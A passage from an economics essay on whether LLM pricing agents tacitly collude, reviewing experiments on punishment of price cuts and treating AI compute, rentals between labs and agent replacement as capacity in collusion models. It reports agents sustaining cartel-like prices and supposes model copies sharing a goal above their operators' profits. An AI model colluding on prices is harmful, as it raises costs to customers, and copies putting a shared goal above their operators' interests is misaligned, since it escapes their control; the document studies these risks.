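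The researchers checked the method on agents that should punish, and both Q-learning agents and a small LLM instructed to punish did so. They also tested agents that cared only about the current period, and repeated some markets with every price multiplied by ten. Rescaling prices should not affect a real collusive agreement, but it changed the results of six of the seven set-ups with openly available LLMs. Those agents seemed to fixate on particular numbers.

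The next table gives some results from the pricing game. The profit scale runs from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly, and a negative figure means the agents earned less than under competition. The first three LLM rows are for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Tran and Yu trained by rewarding profitable prices.

| Agent | Profit | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
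| LLM trained against copies of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| LLM trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| LLM trained against a rival that often undercuts | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompts only | −0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompts only | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompts only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The third and fourth rows show why high prices alone are poor evidence of enforcement. Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, and both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned nearly the same. The agent in the third row kept its price high because it had learned that undercutting brings retaliation. But it had never needed to retaliate and had not learned to, so either copy could have undercut the other safely. The agent in the fourth row had learned to match price cuts, which made a 10 per cent cut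 unprofitable.

The fourth row describes one training run, and only four of nine such runs produced pairs that enforced high prices. Even in the runs that kept prices high, price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable although the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money.

None of the trained LLMs discovered the price war that would have stopped the undercutting rival, although it would have been profitable. In each of the nine runs, the agent had about 40,000 chances to respond to a price cut but tried a price war only 5 to 23 times. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the agents learned it, but mostly used it only in situations like those they had practised in. Q-learning agents, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience.

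Among nine LLM pricing agents that had prompts but no such training, only GPT-5.2 punished. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some of the openly available models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses but never retaliated. Keppo and colleagues quote similar remarks from their agents, so those remarks are weak evidence that the agents would have punished a price cut.

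Tran and Yu also cast doubt on a common statistical test for punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that their agents' prices tended to follow the rival's previous price, as they would if agents punished price cuts. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a version of gpt-oss-20b whose only objective was current profit. Fish and colleagues had better evidence that concern about price wars affects prices. As Garra explains, they inserted such concerns into the agents' notes and prices rose. This doesn't show that agents punish price cuts, because an agent may be concerned about a price war that its rival would never start.

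The audit does not show what more capable agents would do. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, and they did not test agents that use tools. Because the forced price cut lasted only one period, the audit could also miss agents that punish only repeated cheating.

If agents keep prices high only out of habit, the capacity result does not apply. A rival that ignores price cuts inflicts no loss on a cheat however much capacity it has, so reducing its capacity cannot weaken the agreement. If an agent learned in training to avoid price cuts, its behavior may depend on how much its training partner could hurt it rather than on how much its current rivals can.

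Capacity matters directly when agents do retaliate, but if they only match a price cut, the response may be too mild for the models to apply. Suppose the firm with 60 units in the 60-40-30 market undercuts the monopoly price by 1 per cent, and its rivals match the new price forever. The firm gains about 13 in the first period and loses about 0.5 in every later one, so cheating is profitable even at a discount factor of 0.95. Cheating would also be profitable among three equal firms. Deterring small price cuts on identical goods requires a price war, and Tran and Yu's LLMs almost never tried one.

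### How to test unequal capacity directly

A direct test would put LLM agents in the market that Compte and colleagues describe, with identical goods and a fixed limit on each agent's sales per period. Fonseca and Normann did this with people. With software, researchers could run far more markets and check for punishment by forcing one agent to cut its price and seeing how the others respond.

The experiment should include some markets where the model predicts that inequality matters and some where it predicts no effect. The table gives four suitable markets, each with 100 buyers and a monopoly price of 1. The last two columns show the largest firm's gain from cheating and the most it can lose per period of punishment, if the firms share buyers in proportion to capacity.

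| Capacities | δ* | Average price without collusion | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 70, 30, 30 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 0.44 | 0 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 80, 50, 50 | 0.44 | 0 | 35.6 | 44.4 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, inequality should end collusion in the first pair of markets but not in the second. If inequality lowered prices equally in both pairs, the more likely cause would be that unequal agents struggle to settle on a price. The usual discount factor of 0.95 would not work for this test, because all four markets could then sustain the monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues found that agents told to care more about future profit charged more, so researchers could set the discount factor in the prompt. They would still have to check that the agents behaved as if it were 0.5.

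The prediction for the 70-30-30 market assumes constant shares. A more flexible agreement might survive there at a discount factor of 0.5, so the researchers should also test more unequal capacities. They should compare prices in each market with that market's competitive level.

In each market, the researchers would then copy a running session and force the largest agent to undercut its rivals. They could measure how much it gained, how its rivals responded, and how much it lost afterwards. In some sessions, the researchers should tell the agents to punish any price cut as hard as they can. If the large agent still profits from cheating in the 70-30-30 market but not in the others, its rivals' limited capacity is the likely reason. Sessions without those instructions would show whether agents punish on their own. If they don't, any effect of capacity on prices must have another cause.

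The number of sessions needed depends on how much a model's prices vary from one session to the next. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek pairs all settled at similar prices, so ten sessions were enough to detect large differences. Tran and Yu's eight GPT-5.2 sessions ranged from low prices to prices above the monopoly level. Ten sessions per market would probably be too few for agents that vary this much.

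## What corresponds to productive capacity for AI agents

In the models, capacity is the most that something like a factory or a spring can produce. AI agents that sell services or set prices may have nothing like this, but other things limit how much they can do. The results about capacity apply to these agents only if one of those limits has the same effect as capacity does in the models.

### The three jobs of capacity

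A colluding firm's capacity limits what it can gain by cheating, because it cannot sell more than it can make. Its capacity also limits how much it can harm another firm that cheats, because it can take only as many customers as it can serve. When the other firms punish it, their capacity determines what it keeps, because they cannot take customers they are unable to serve.

In the 60-40-30 market, for example, the largest firm can win 14 extra buyers by cheating. Its rivals can punish it by taking 16 of its usual 46 buyers, which leaves it with 30.

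Anything that does all three jobs for a group of agents can replace capacity in the models. Something that does only one or two may still affect collusion, but the threshold L/(L + R) does not apply to it.

Extending the models to agents in this way is an inference, and most experiments with pricing agents do not test it because they set no limit on sales. There is better evidence on how companies hold, ration and rent computing power.

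Suppose three agents compete for 100 translation jobs a day, and customers will pay up to $10 per job. The table shows how well each candidate performs the three functions of capacity.

| Candidate | Limits the gain from cheating? | Limits harm to a cheat? | Determines what a member keeps while punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, if more is slow to get | Yes, if more is slow to get | Yes, if the others run short of it |
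| Money | Only if the agent pays before it earns | Yes, until the money runs out | Rarely |
| Stock of goods | Yes | Yes, until the stock runs out | Yes, if the others run out |
| Access to accounts, tools, data or equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes, for work the others cannot do |
| Skill | Changes the profit per job, not the number of jobs | Partly | Partly |
| Ability to detect cheating | No | Yes | No |
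| Control of something the others need | No | Yes, regardless of size | Yes, if it can stop the others from punishing |

### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the closest equivalent to productive capacity for AI agents, which run on specialised chips in data centres. If three operators have enough compute for 60, 40 and 30 translation jobs a day, the market works like the one with three unequal firms.

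An operator can increase output by starting more copies of its agent, whereas a manufacturer may need a second factory. The operator's capacity is limited by what the copies need, usually hardware, money or permission. If an operator has chips for 100 jobs a day, a budget for 60 and an account that allows 30, its capacity is 30, and more chips would not raise it.

The number of chips is only a rough guide to the number of jobs agents can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The amount of computation per job also changes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the text processed per task faster than the price of processing it fell. As a result, the price of a completed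 task stopped falling.

Operators can also get more work from the same compute by switching to a cheaper model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. For collusion, the useful measure of capacity is how many jobs an agent can complete per period at a quality that customers accept.

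Compute also acts as a fixed capacity only while members cannot get more of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put newly delivered hardware to work in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Even weeks are a long time for agents that change prices every hour. But if every operator could rent enough existing chips within minutes to handle all 100 jobs, each would in effect have a capacity of 100, however much compute it held beforehand.

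Between these extremes, it matters who can add compute first. A cheat chooses when to cut its price, so it can rent extra chips beforehand. The others start adding compute only after they notice the cut, but they have more time to expand because a price war lasts longer than the cheat's initial gain.

Production is also free in the models, whereas rented compute has a price. Suppose each job needs $2 of compute. An agent that rents by the hour loses money on any job priced below $2, while an agent that has already paid for its chips does not. If the renter tries to punish the other agent, it will be reluctant to push the price below $2, so the other agent can keep almost $2 on every job it still wins. Paying for compute in advance can therefore protect an agent in a price war even if it can handle no more jobs than its rivals. The protection is weaker if the agent could rent its chips to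 someone else, because it gives up that rent when it uses them for low-priced translation jobs.

### How unequally companies hold compute

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates how much compute the largest developers use. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. The next table gives its estimates for the end of 2025 from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and adds each developer's share of the five-company total.

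| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

OpenAI had almost three times as much as SpaceXAI, although the ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been the largest user.

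Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the world's AI compute to Google and just over 5 per cent to all Chinese companies together. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by location, 72 per cent of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

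These figures do not measure capacity as the models define it, because they include compute for research and training as well as for running agents. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the rest to serve customers. In a price war, a developer could switch chips from research to running agents, so its spare capacity may be much larger than the number of idle chips suggests. The figures also don't measure inequality among businesses that run a few bidding agents, which hold far less compute than any company in the table.

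In the capacity model, unequal compute matters only when the members together have more than enough compute to do all the jobs, but the largest member's rivals alone have too little.

Compute was scarce in 2026. By May, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked the resulting shortage to limits on how much customers could use Claude. The company doubled one of those limits for most paying subscribers after agreeing to rent more compute from SpaceX, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

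Supply is also growing quickly. If rivals could handle 30 per cent of the jobs in a market of fixed size and their capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, they could handle all of them within ten months. But demand may grow as fast or faster, so we cannot tell from global figures whether compute is scarce in a particular market.

### Money and stock

Money is a poor analogue of capacity in the translation market. An agent with $1,000 in the bank loses as much income in a price war as an agent with no savings. Savings may keep an agent in business, but they do not change the profits compared in the no-deviation condition.

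Money is more useful to a punisher. If punishing a cheat means selling below cost, a member with more cash can do it for longer, but only until the cash runs out. At a loss of $100 a day, $1,000 pays for ten days of price war, so the threat does little to deter a cheat that can wait eleven days.

Money is much closer to capacity when the agents are lenders. Suppose three lending agents have $60, $40 and $30, and 100 borrowers want $1 each. No agent can lend more than it has, whether to cheat or to punish, and the largest keeps the 30 borrowers that the others cannot fund. The comparison holds as long as borrowers repay before the next round.

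Stock limits sales in the same way for an agent that runs a shop. Keppo and colleagues mention a small real shop where Anthropic let Claude set the prices. An agent with 60 drinks on its shelves cannot sell 100, however cheap they are. But stock runs out as it sells, like the airline seats in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. A shop's weekly deliveries correspond to capacity only if the members also set prices weekly.

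### Access to accounts, tools, data and equipment

Some forms of access work like capacity. An account that allows 30 jobs a day limits an agent as much as having only enough chips for 30 jobs a day. Equipment limits physical work in the same way, so an agent with three delivery vans cannot take over the customers of an agent with twenty.

Other forms of access determine which jobs an agent can do rather than how many. Suppose 40 of the 100 translation jobs involve hospital records, and only the smallest operator, with compute for 30 jobs, has permission to open them. In a price war, it can fill all its compute with hospital work at the full price. The others cannot hurt it by cutting prices, and it has nothing to gain from joining their agreement. In the ordinary 60-40-30 market, the smallest firm has no such protected income.

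A supplier can also withdraw access at short notice. In May 2026, xAI gave customers about two weeks' notice that it would retire several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast. Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that one user, who had just moved a project to that model, complained that there was no comparable replacement. An operator in that position could keep all its chips and money but be unable to punish anyone until it had adapted its agent to another model.

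### Skill and the ability to detect cheating

An agent's skill affects its profit per job more directly than the number of jobs it can handle. Suppose two translation agents can each handle 60 jobs a day and split 100 jobs evenly at $10 each. The skilled agent makes fewer mistakes and spends $2 per job on corrections, while the other spends $5. If the skilled agent cheats by slightly undercutting the $10 price, it wins 10 more jobs and gains almost $80. The other agent would gain almost $50 by doing the same. In a price war at $5, the skilled agent still earns $3 per job and the other earns nothing.

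Skill therefore affects both the temptation to cheat and the profit during punishment. But neither agent can take more than 10 jobs from the other, so giving one agent more skill differs from giving it more capacity.

Skill and capacity are no longer separate when skill changes how much compute a job needs. An agent that succeeds at the first attempt can complete more jobs on the same chips than one that needs three, so its skill adds capacity. Skill can also reduce capacity if the better agent spends much longer reasoning about each job. Keppo and colleagues' finding that differences in model size hardly affected prices does not cover these cases, because a larger model brought no extra volume in their experiment.

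An agent's skill at punishing is separate from its capacity. Extra compute would not make an agent more of a threat if it never punishes price cuts, and most of Tran and Yu's language-model agents did not punish them.

Keppo and colleagues' version of the no-deviation condition implies that an agent that misses most price cuts is also less of a threat than its compute suggests. An agent that sees every price can still do little to punish a cut if it can handle only one job a day.

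Members can also share what they see. Suppose only the smallest of the three agents, with compute for 30 jobs, can observe the others' bids. If it tells the middle agent that the largest has cheated, the two can respond with their combined compute, enough for 70 jobs. Neither has gained compute, but the middle agent can now use its own for punishment. This works only if the middle agent believes the report. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the reasoning behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate.

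### Renting compute from a rival

An agent's capacity may depend on something another member controls, such as the data centre it runs on, whereas competitors rarely control a firm's factories. If the cheat owns the data centre, it may be able to switch off the agent trying to punish it.

AI developers rent compute from their rivals. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that this was equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or a quarter of the compute Anthropic had used at the end of 2025.

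The two companies later expanded the arrangement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice.

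Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

Terms like these would affect a collusive agreement between a landlord and its tenant, though none of this suggests that the two companies collude. Suppose the landlord cheats, the tenant starts a price war, and the landlord immediately gives 90 days' notice. If prices change daily, the tenant can still punish for 90 periods, which is enough to deter most cheating. If the two compete for quarterly contracts, the tenant can punish for only one period, which was never enough in the earlier example of two firms that can each serve every buyer.

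The tenant may find other compute before the notice period ends. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so losing SpaceX would not shut it down. A tenant with only one supplier would be much more vulnerable to losing it.

Cutting off a tenant also costs the landlord its rent. SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). But SpaceX told the Commission in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity because compute was so scarce. A shortage therefore makes it cheaper for a landlord to cut off a tenant, and harder for the tenant to replace the lost compute.

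An AI company can also both supply its competitors and depend on them. Google rents compute to Anthropic and is a customer of SpaceX, while its own AI lab competes with both. If members of a collusive group supplied one another, each could threaten to stop. Such threats might sustain an agreement even if some members had too little compute to win a price war.

### Refusing to deal instead of cutting prices

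Agents that buy services, data or tools from one another could punish cheating without changing their prices, by refusing to deal with the cheater, as a landlord does when it ends a tenant's lease. Agents in the pricing experiments could not do this, because they could respond to a rival only through their own price or output.

Suppose the three translation agents have compute for 60, 40 and 30 jobs. Twenty of the largest agent's daily jobs are contracts that need a legal check, which only the smallest agent can do, at $2 per check. If the largest agent cheats and the smallest refuses to do more checks, the largest loses $8 on each of those jobs, or $160 a day, while the smallest loses $40 a day in fees. In a price war, the smallest agent would have only enough spare compute to take about seven jobs from the largest, worth $70.

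A small member can therefore punish strongly if the others cannot replace what it supplies. But if another company offers the same check for $3, the refusal costs the largest agent only $1 per job, or $20 a day. The harm depends on the target's best alternative, which cannot be measured by counting chips or jobs.

Refusing to supply a cheat also hurts mainly the cheat, whereas a price war hurts every member. Punishment was similarly targeted in the experiments by Nikiforakis and colleagues, where players paid to reduce the earnings of one chosen person. A large member that is unwilling to start a price war could instead stop supplying the cheat and keep its own prices high.

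The threat is harder to organise when several members can supply the same thing. If the middle agent can also do legal checks, both it and the smallest agent have to refuse to do them for the cheat, and each would earn $40 a day by taking the work the other turned down. The group then has to punish members that keep dealing with the cheat, much as Fudenberg and Maskin's players punish anyone who fails to carry out a punishment.

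### Who the member is

In the models of collusion, a firm sets its own price, keeps the profit and controls its capacity. With AI agents, these roles can be split among different parties. A running copy of the agent may choose the price, while the profit goes to its operator, the business that deploys it. A developer may supply the AI model, and a cloud company may own the chips.

The no-deviation condition compares profits, so the member is best defined as the party whose profit guides the decision to cheat, which is normally the operator. For example, Keppo and colleagues' agents had no money of their own, but they maximised the profit described in their instructions and gave future profit the weight those instructions specified. A copy that runs for a single job has no future income to protect, but the threat of a price war can still deter it if it is instructed to maximise the operator's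 long-run profit.

Counting each copy as a separate member would understate the discount factor needed for collusion. Suppose each copy can handle 10 jobs a day, and three operators run six, four and three copies. Thirteen independent members of equal size would need a discount factor of only 0.23 to collude. The three operators need 0.46 because the largest operator's six copies will not punish one another.

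Operators that use the same model remain separate members as long as each agent works for its own operator's profit. Their agents may reason alike and choose similar prices, but each operator could still gain by undercutting the rest. If copies working for different operators instead shared a goal that they put ahead of their operators' profits, they would have no reason to cheat one another, and the model would count as a single member. Unequal compute among the copies would not undermine their collusion, because it would not depend on the threat of punishment.

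It can also be unclear whose capacity a chip represents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, while Epoch AI's figures for users credit it to the developer that rents it. For a price war, the user's figure is normally better, because the user decides which jobs the chips do. The owner's figure matters if the owner can take the chips back before the punishment has had much effect.

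The same test helps with a case Epoch AI considers debatable. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, on compute that might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control how Microsoft runs the chips, so for this purpose they count as Microsoft's capacity.

When an AI developer has a parent company, the relevant capacity may be the parent's. Google DeepMind used an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Google as a whole owned about 5 million. If Google makes the decisions, DeepMind's figure understates the capacity Google could use in a price war. But Google could use the rest only by taking chips away from its cloud customers or from services such as search and advertising.

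## When unequal capacity would matter among AI agents: a worked example

Suppose three operators run agents that do the same job, such as sorting customer emails. Customers want 1,000 tasks done a day and will pay up to $1 for each. The largest operator has compute for 900 tasks a day, and the other two have compute for 200 each. All three have already paid for their compute, so an extra task costs them nothing. This simplified example uses invented numbers to illustrate the Compte, Jenny and Rey model.

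### Before anyone rents compute

If the operators agree to charge $1 and divide the tasks in proportion to compute, the largest does 692 tasks a day and the others do 154 each. By charging slightly less than $1, the largest could do 900 tasks and gain $208 in a day. Its rivals can then cut their prices as far as they like, but they have compute for only 400 tasks. The other 600 still go to the largest operator at the full price, so it loses only $92 per day of punishment. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss:

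δ* = 208 / (208 + 92) = 0.69.

The largest operator can earn that $600 a day without an agreement, by charging $1 and serving the customers its rivals can't. It would never charge less than about 67 cents, because even 900 tasks at that price bring in only $600. The small operators can therefore sell all their capacity at just under 67 cents and earn about $133 each. Together the three earn $867 a day without colluding, so the average price is already 87 cents. Collusion is hard to sustain here, and it would raise that average by only 13 cents.

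### After the small operators rent compute

Now suppose each small operator rents enough compute to do 500 tasks a day. Together they can serve the whole market, so the largest operator is no longer guaranteed any customers. Its proportional share falls to 474 tasks. It could gain $426 by cheating, about twice as much as before, but it would lose all $474 on each day of punishment, about five times as much as before. The threshold falls to 426/900, or 0.47.

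Without an agreement, the price would now fall to zero. Collusion is therefore worth $1,000 a day to the group, up from $133, and is easier to sustain.

The next table shows the largest operator's gains and losses at other levels of compute. That operator has compute for 900 tasks in every row except the last, where all three operators have compute for 1,000.

| Compute of each small operator | Tasks the largest is sure of | Gain from cheating | Loss per day of punishment | δ* | Average price without an agreement |
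|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | $208 | $92 | 0.69 | $0.87 |
| 300 | 400 | $300 | $200 | 0.60 | $0.67 |
| 400 | 200 | $371 | $329 | 0.53 | $0.38 |
| 500 | 0 | $426 | $474 | 0.47 | $0 |
| 700 | 0 | $509 | $391 | 0.57 | $0 |
| 1,000 (all three) | 0 | $667 | $333 | 0.67 | $0 |

Renting compute makes collusion easier only until each operator can handle 500 tasks. Beyond that, a price war already drives the price to zero, so extra compute only increases the temptation to cheat. In the last row, the threshold depends only on the number of operators and is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

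The largest operator may not welcome its rivals' extra compute, even though it makes collusion possible. At a discount factor of 0.6, the operators cannot collude with constant shares until the others rent compute, and the largest earns $600 a day under competition. Its proportional share of the collusive profit would be only $474. The members could give it a larger share, but at this discount factor each small operator needs at least 200 tasks to stay in the agreement. That leaves at most 600 tasks for the largest, so it earns no more than it did under competition.

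With proportional shares, each small operator earns $263 a day instead of $133, so renting is profitable if compute for an extra task costs less than about 43 cents a day. Customers pay 13 cents more per task.

### Renting only after someone cheats

Under the agreement, each small operator would use only 263 of its 500 tasks' worth of compute. It might prefer to save money by leasing the rest only if the largest operator cheats.

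In early 2026 that would have been difficult. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that providers had sold out of chips to rent on demand, and that most rental contracts ran for at least six months. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, and half had none. Later in the year, some start-ups that resell leased compute began buying their own chips because they were struggling to get enough, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some developers may have committed to more compute than they can use, so the shortage may since have eased for some buyers.

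Even if compute is available, the small operators may not want to rent it once a price war has started. With capacity for 500 tasks each, they would earn nothing. If one of them rented only enough to reach 400, the largest operator would again be sure of 100 tasks and would never charge less than 11 cents. The small operator that rented less could then earn about $44 a day and would pay less rent. So a threat to rent 300 tasks' worth of compute for a permanent price war is not credible.

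A long contract signed beforehand solves this problem because the operator owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. Long contracts make it harder to add compute in response to cheating, but an operator that signs one early makes its threat to punish more believable.

### How quickly the others react

All these thresholds are discount factors per period, and a period is the time rivals take to respond. If the agents see one another's prices and can change their own every day, a period is one day. An operator that values a dollar next year at 90 cents today has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Its daily factor is the 365th root of 0.9, or about 0.9997.

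This is far above every threshold in the table. If the operators reacted to each other daily, they could sustain the monopoly price however they divided the compute, so inequality would not affect whether they could collude. It would matter only if punishment were slow or the operators did not expect to compete for long.

If rivals take τ periods to react, Compte and colleagues' condition for collusion becomes

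δ^τ ≥ δ*.

Taking logarithms gives the longest delay that the agreement can tolerate:

τ = ln δ* / ln δ.

With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the operators could take about three and a half years to react when the threshold is 0.69, and seven years when it is 0.47. Agents that watch prices would rarely be that slow.

With a daily factor of 0.99, the longest delay is about 36 days at a threshold of 0.69 and 74 days at 0.47. The agents could collude in either case if they bid for one-month contracts, and in neither case if the contracts lasted three months. With two-month contracts, they could collude only after the small operators had rented compute. The same is true of any contract length between about 36 and 74 days, so in that range the division of compute determines whether the agents could collude.

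A daily discount factor of 0.99 is very low for a business, because it makes a dollar received a year from now worth less than 3 cents today. An operator would normally be that impatient only if it expected the arrangement to end soon.

### When the lease can end

Rented compute lowers the threshold only while the small operators keep it. Suppose they rent their extra compute from the largest operator, which can cancel the leases with 90 days' notice, and they cannot find a replacement. The largest operator undercuts them and gives notice on the same day. It earns nothing for 90 days because of the price war, but then its rivals are back to 200 tasks each and it earns $600 a day, compared with $474 under the agreement.

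A patient landlord would accept that. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the notice period would have to be more than two years to deter the landlord from cheating. For a much less patient landlord, with a daily factor of 0.99, about 25 days would be enough. Patience usually helps collusion, but here it makes cheating more attractive because the punishment is temporary and the benefit of weakening rivals is permanent.

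The calculation ignores the rent that the landlord would lose, which can be very large. According to *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute in December 2026.

A landlord may also want its chips back for ordinary commercial reasons. An earlier 凤凰网 article, *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX might have to take compute back if it became extremely scarce. In the example, taking the chips back would raise the threshold from 0.47 to 0.69 again, whatever the landlord's motive.

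The landlord might not even be able to use the chips well itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX leased out the data centre after slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to combine with its other sites. Taking back such a site could weaken the tenant more than it strengthened the landlord.

### How long the agents last

Operators regularly replace their agents with new versions. If replacement ends an agreement, a chance ρ of replacement in each period reduces the effective discount factor from δ to (1 − ρ)δ, as the risk of being wiped out by an innovator does in Ivaldi and colleagues' report. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement each day, the agreement lasts 100 days on average, and a daily discount factor of 0.9997 falls to about 0.99.

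The next table gives the shortest average life, in days, at which the operators could still collude. It assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and a constant daily chance of ending.

| Days before rivals react | Small operators with 200 tasks each | Small operators with 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 84 | 41 |
| 90 | 264 | 125 |

If rivals react within a day, even agents that last a week on average can collude in both markets. If the agents compete for three-month contracts and last six months on average, they can collude only after the small operators have rented compute.

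The formula assumes that nobody knows when the agreement will end. If everyone knows when the agents will stop and their successors will start afresh, the agreement unravels, as any agreement with a known last period does. A supplier that announces a model's retirement two weeks ahead could therefore end the agreement on the day of the announcement.

But the agreement can survive the switch to a new version, because the operator is still in the market and punishment would still reduce its profit. A successor continues the agreement if it has the same long-run goal, knows what has happened so far, and responds to price cuts as the old agent did. The old agent must also care about the profit the operator will earn after the switch, or it will have a reason to cheat just before it is replaced.

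An operator who replaced the model could pass on most of this by keeping the agent's instructions and records. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, each prompt contained the agent's discount factor, its latest plan and up to 100 rounds of market history. A new model could be given the same prompt, although it might interpret the plan differently. A hundred rounds is more than three months if prices change daily but only about four days if they change hourly, so an agent with this set-up could lose the record of why a long price war began.

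It also matters whose agent is replaced. If the cheat's operator installs a new agent, the rivals still have their records and can punish the operator through the new agent. If the rivals replace their own agents and lose their records, the cheat may escape punishment.

### What the example leaves out

All three operators have the same discount factor in the example, but in practice each operator would choose its own agent's time horizon. The effect of different horizons depends on which operators are patient. Suppose cheating leads to permanent competition and the small operators have a discount factor of 0.9 per period. They would then accept 140 tasks each, leaving 720 for the largest, which would need a discount factor of only 0.60 instead of 0.69. But if the largest operator's agent ignored future profit, no division of the tasks would sustain collusion.

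Demand is also constant in the example. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that when firms have no capacity limits, cheating is most tempting while demand is temporarily high, because there are more sales to win and the punishment comes later, when demand is back to normal. Limited compute can change this. With the original capacities of 900, 200 and 200, the largest operator gains most from cheating on a day with 900 tasks, when it gains $277. On a day with 1,300 tasks, all the agents are fully busy at $1 per task, and nobody gains by undercutting. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints* credits Staiger and Wolak with showing in 1992 that capacity limits can reverse the usual link between booms and price wars. It adds that they overlook how capacity limits also change how severe later punishments can be.

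Lasting growth has a different effect. If demand and everyone's compute grow by 5 per cent a year, a yearly discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.945, because there will be more profit to lose later. If demand grows by 30 per cent and nobody adds compute, there is enough work for every agent at the full price, so the operators have no reason to collude.

The operators in the example can punish only by cutting prices. If the small operators could also withhold something the largest one needs, costing it $100 a day, its loss per day of punishment would rise from $92 to $192. Its threshold would fall from 0.69 to 0.52 without anyone renting more compute. Something would still have to deter the small operators from cheating.

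Finally, the model assumes that each agent maximises its operator's profit. An agent that keeps its price high out of habit might not cheat even when cheating would raise profit, so the agreement could survive below the threshold. If the small operators' agents never respond to price cuts, the largest operator can cut its price and do 900 tasks a day indefinitely instead of 692, however much compute its rivals have rented.
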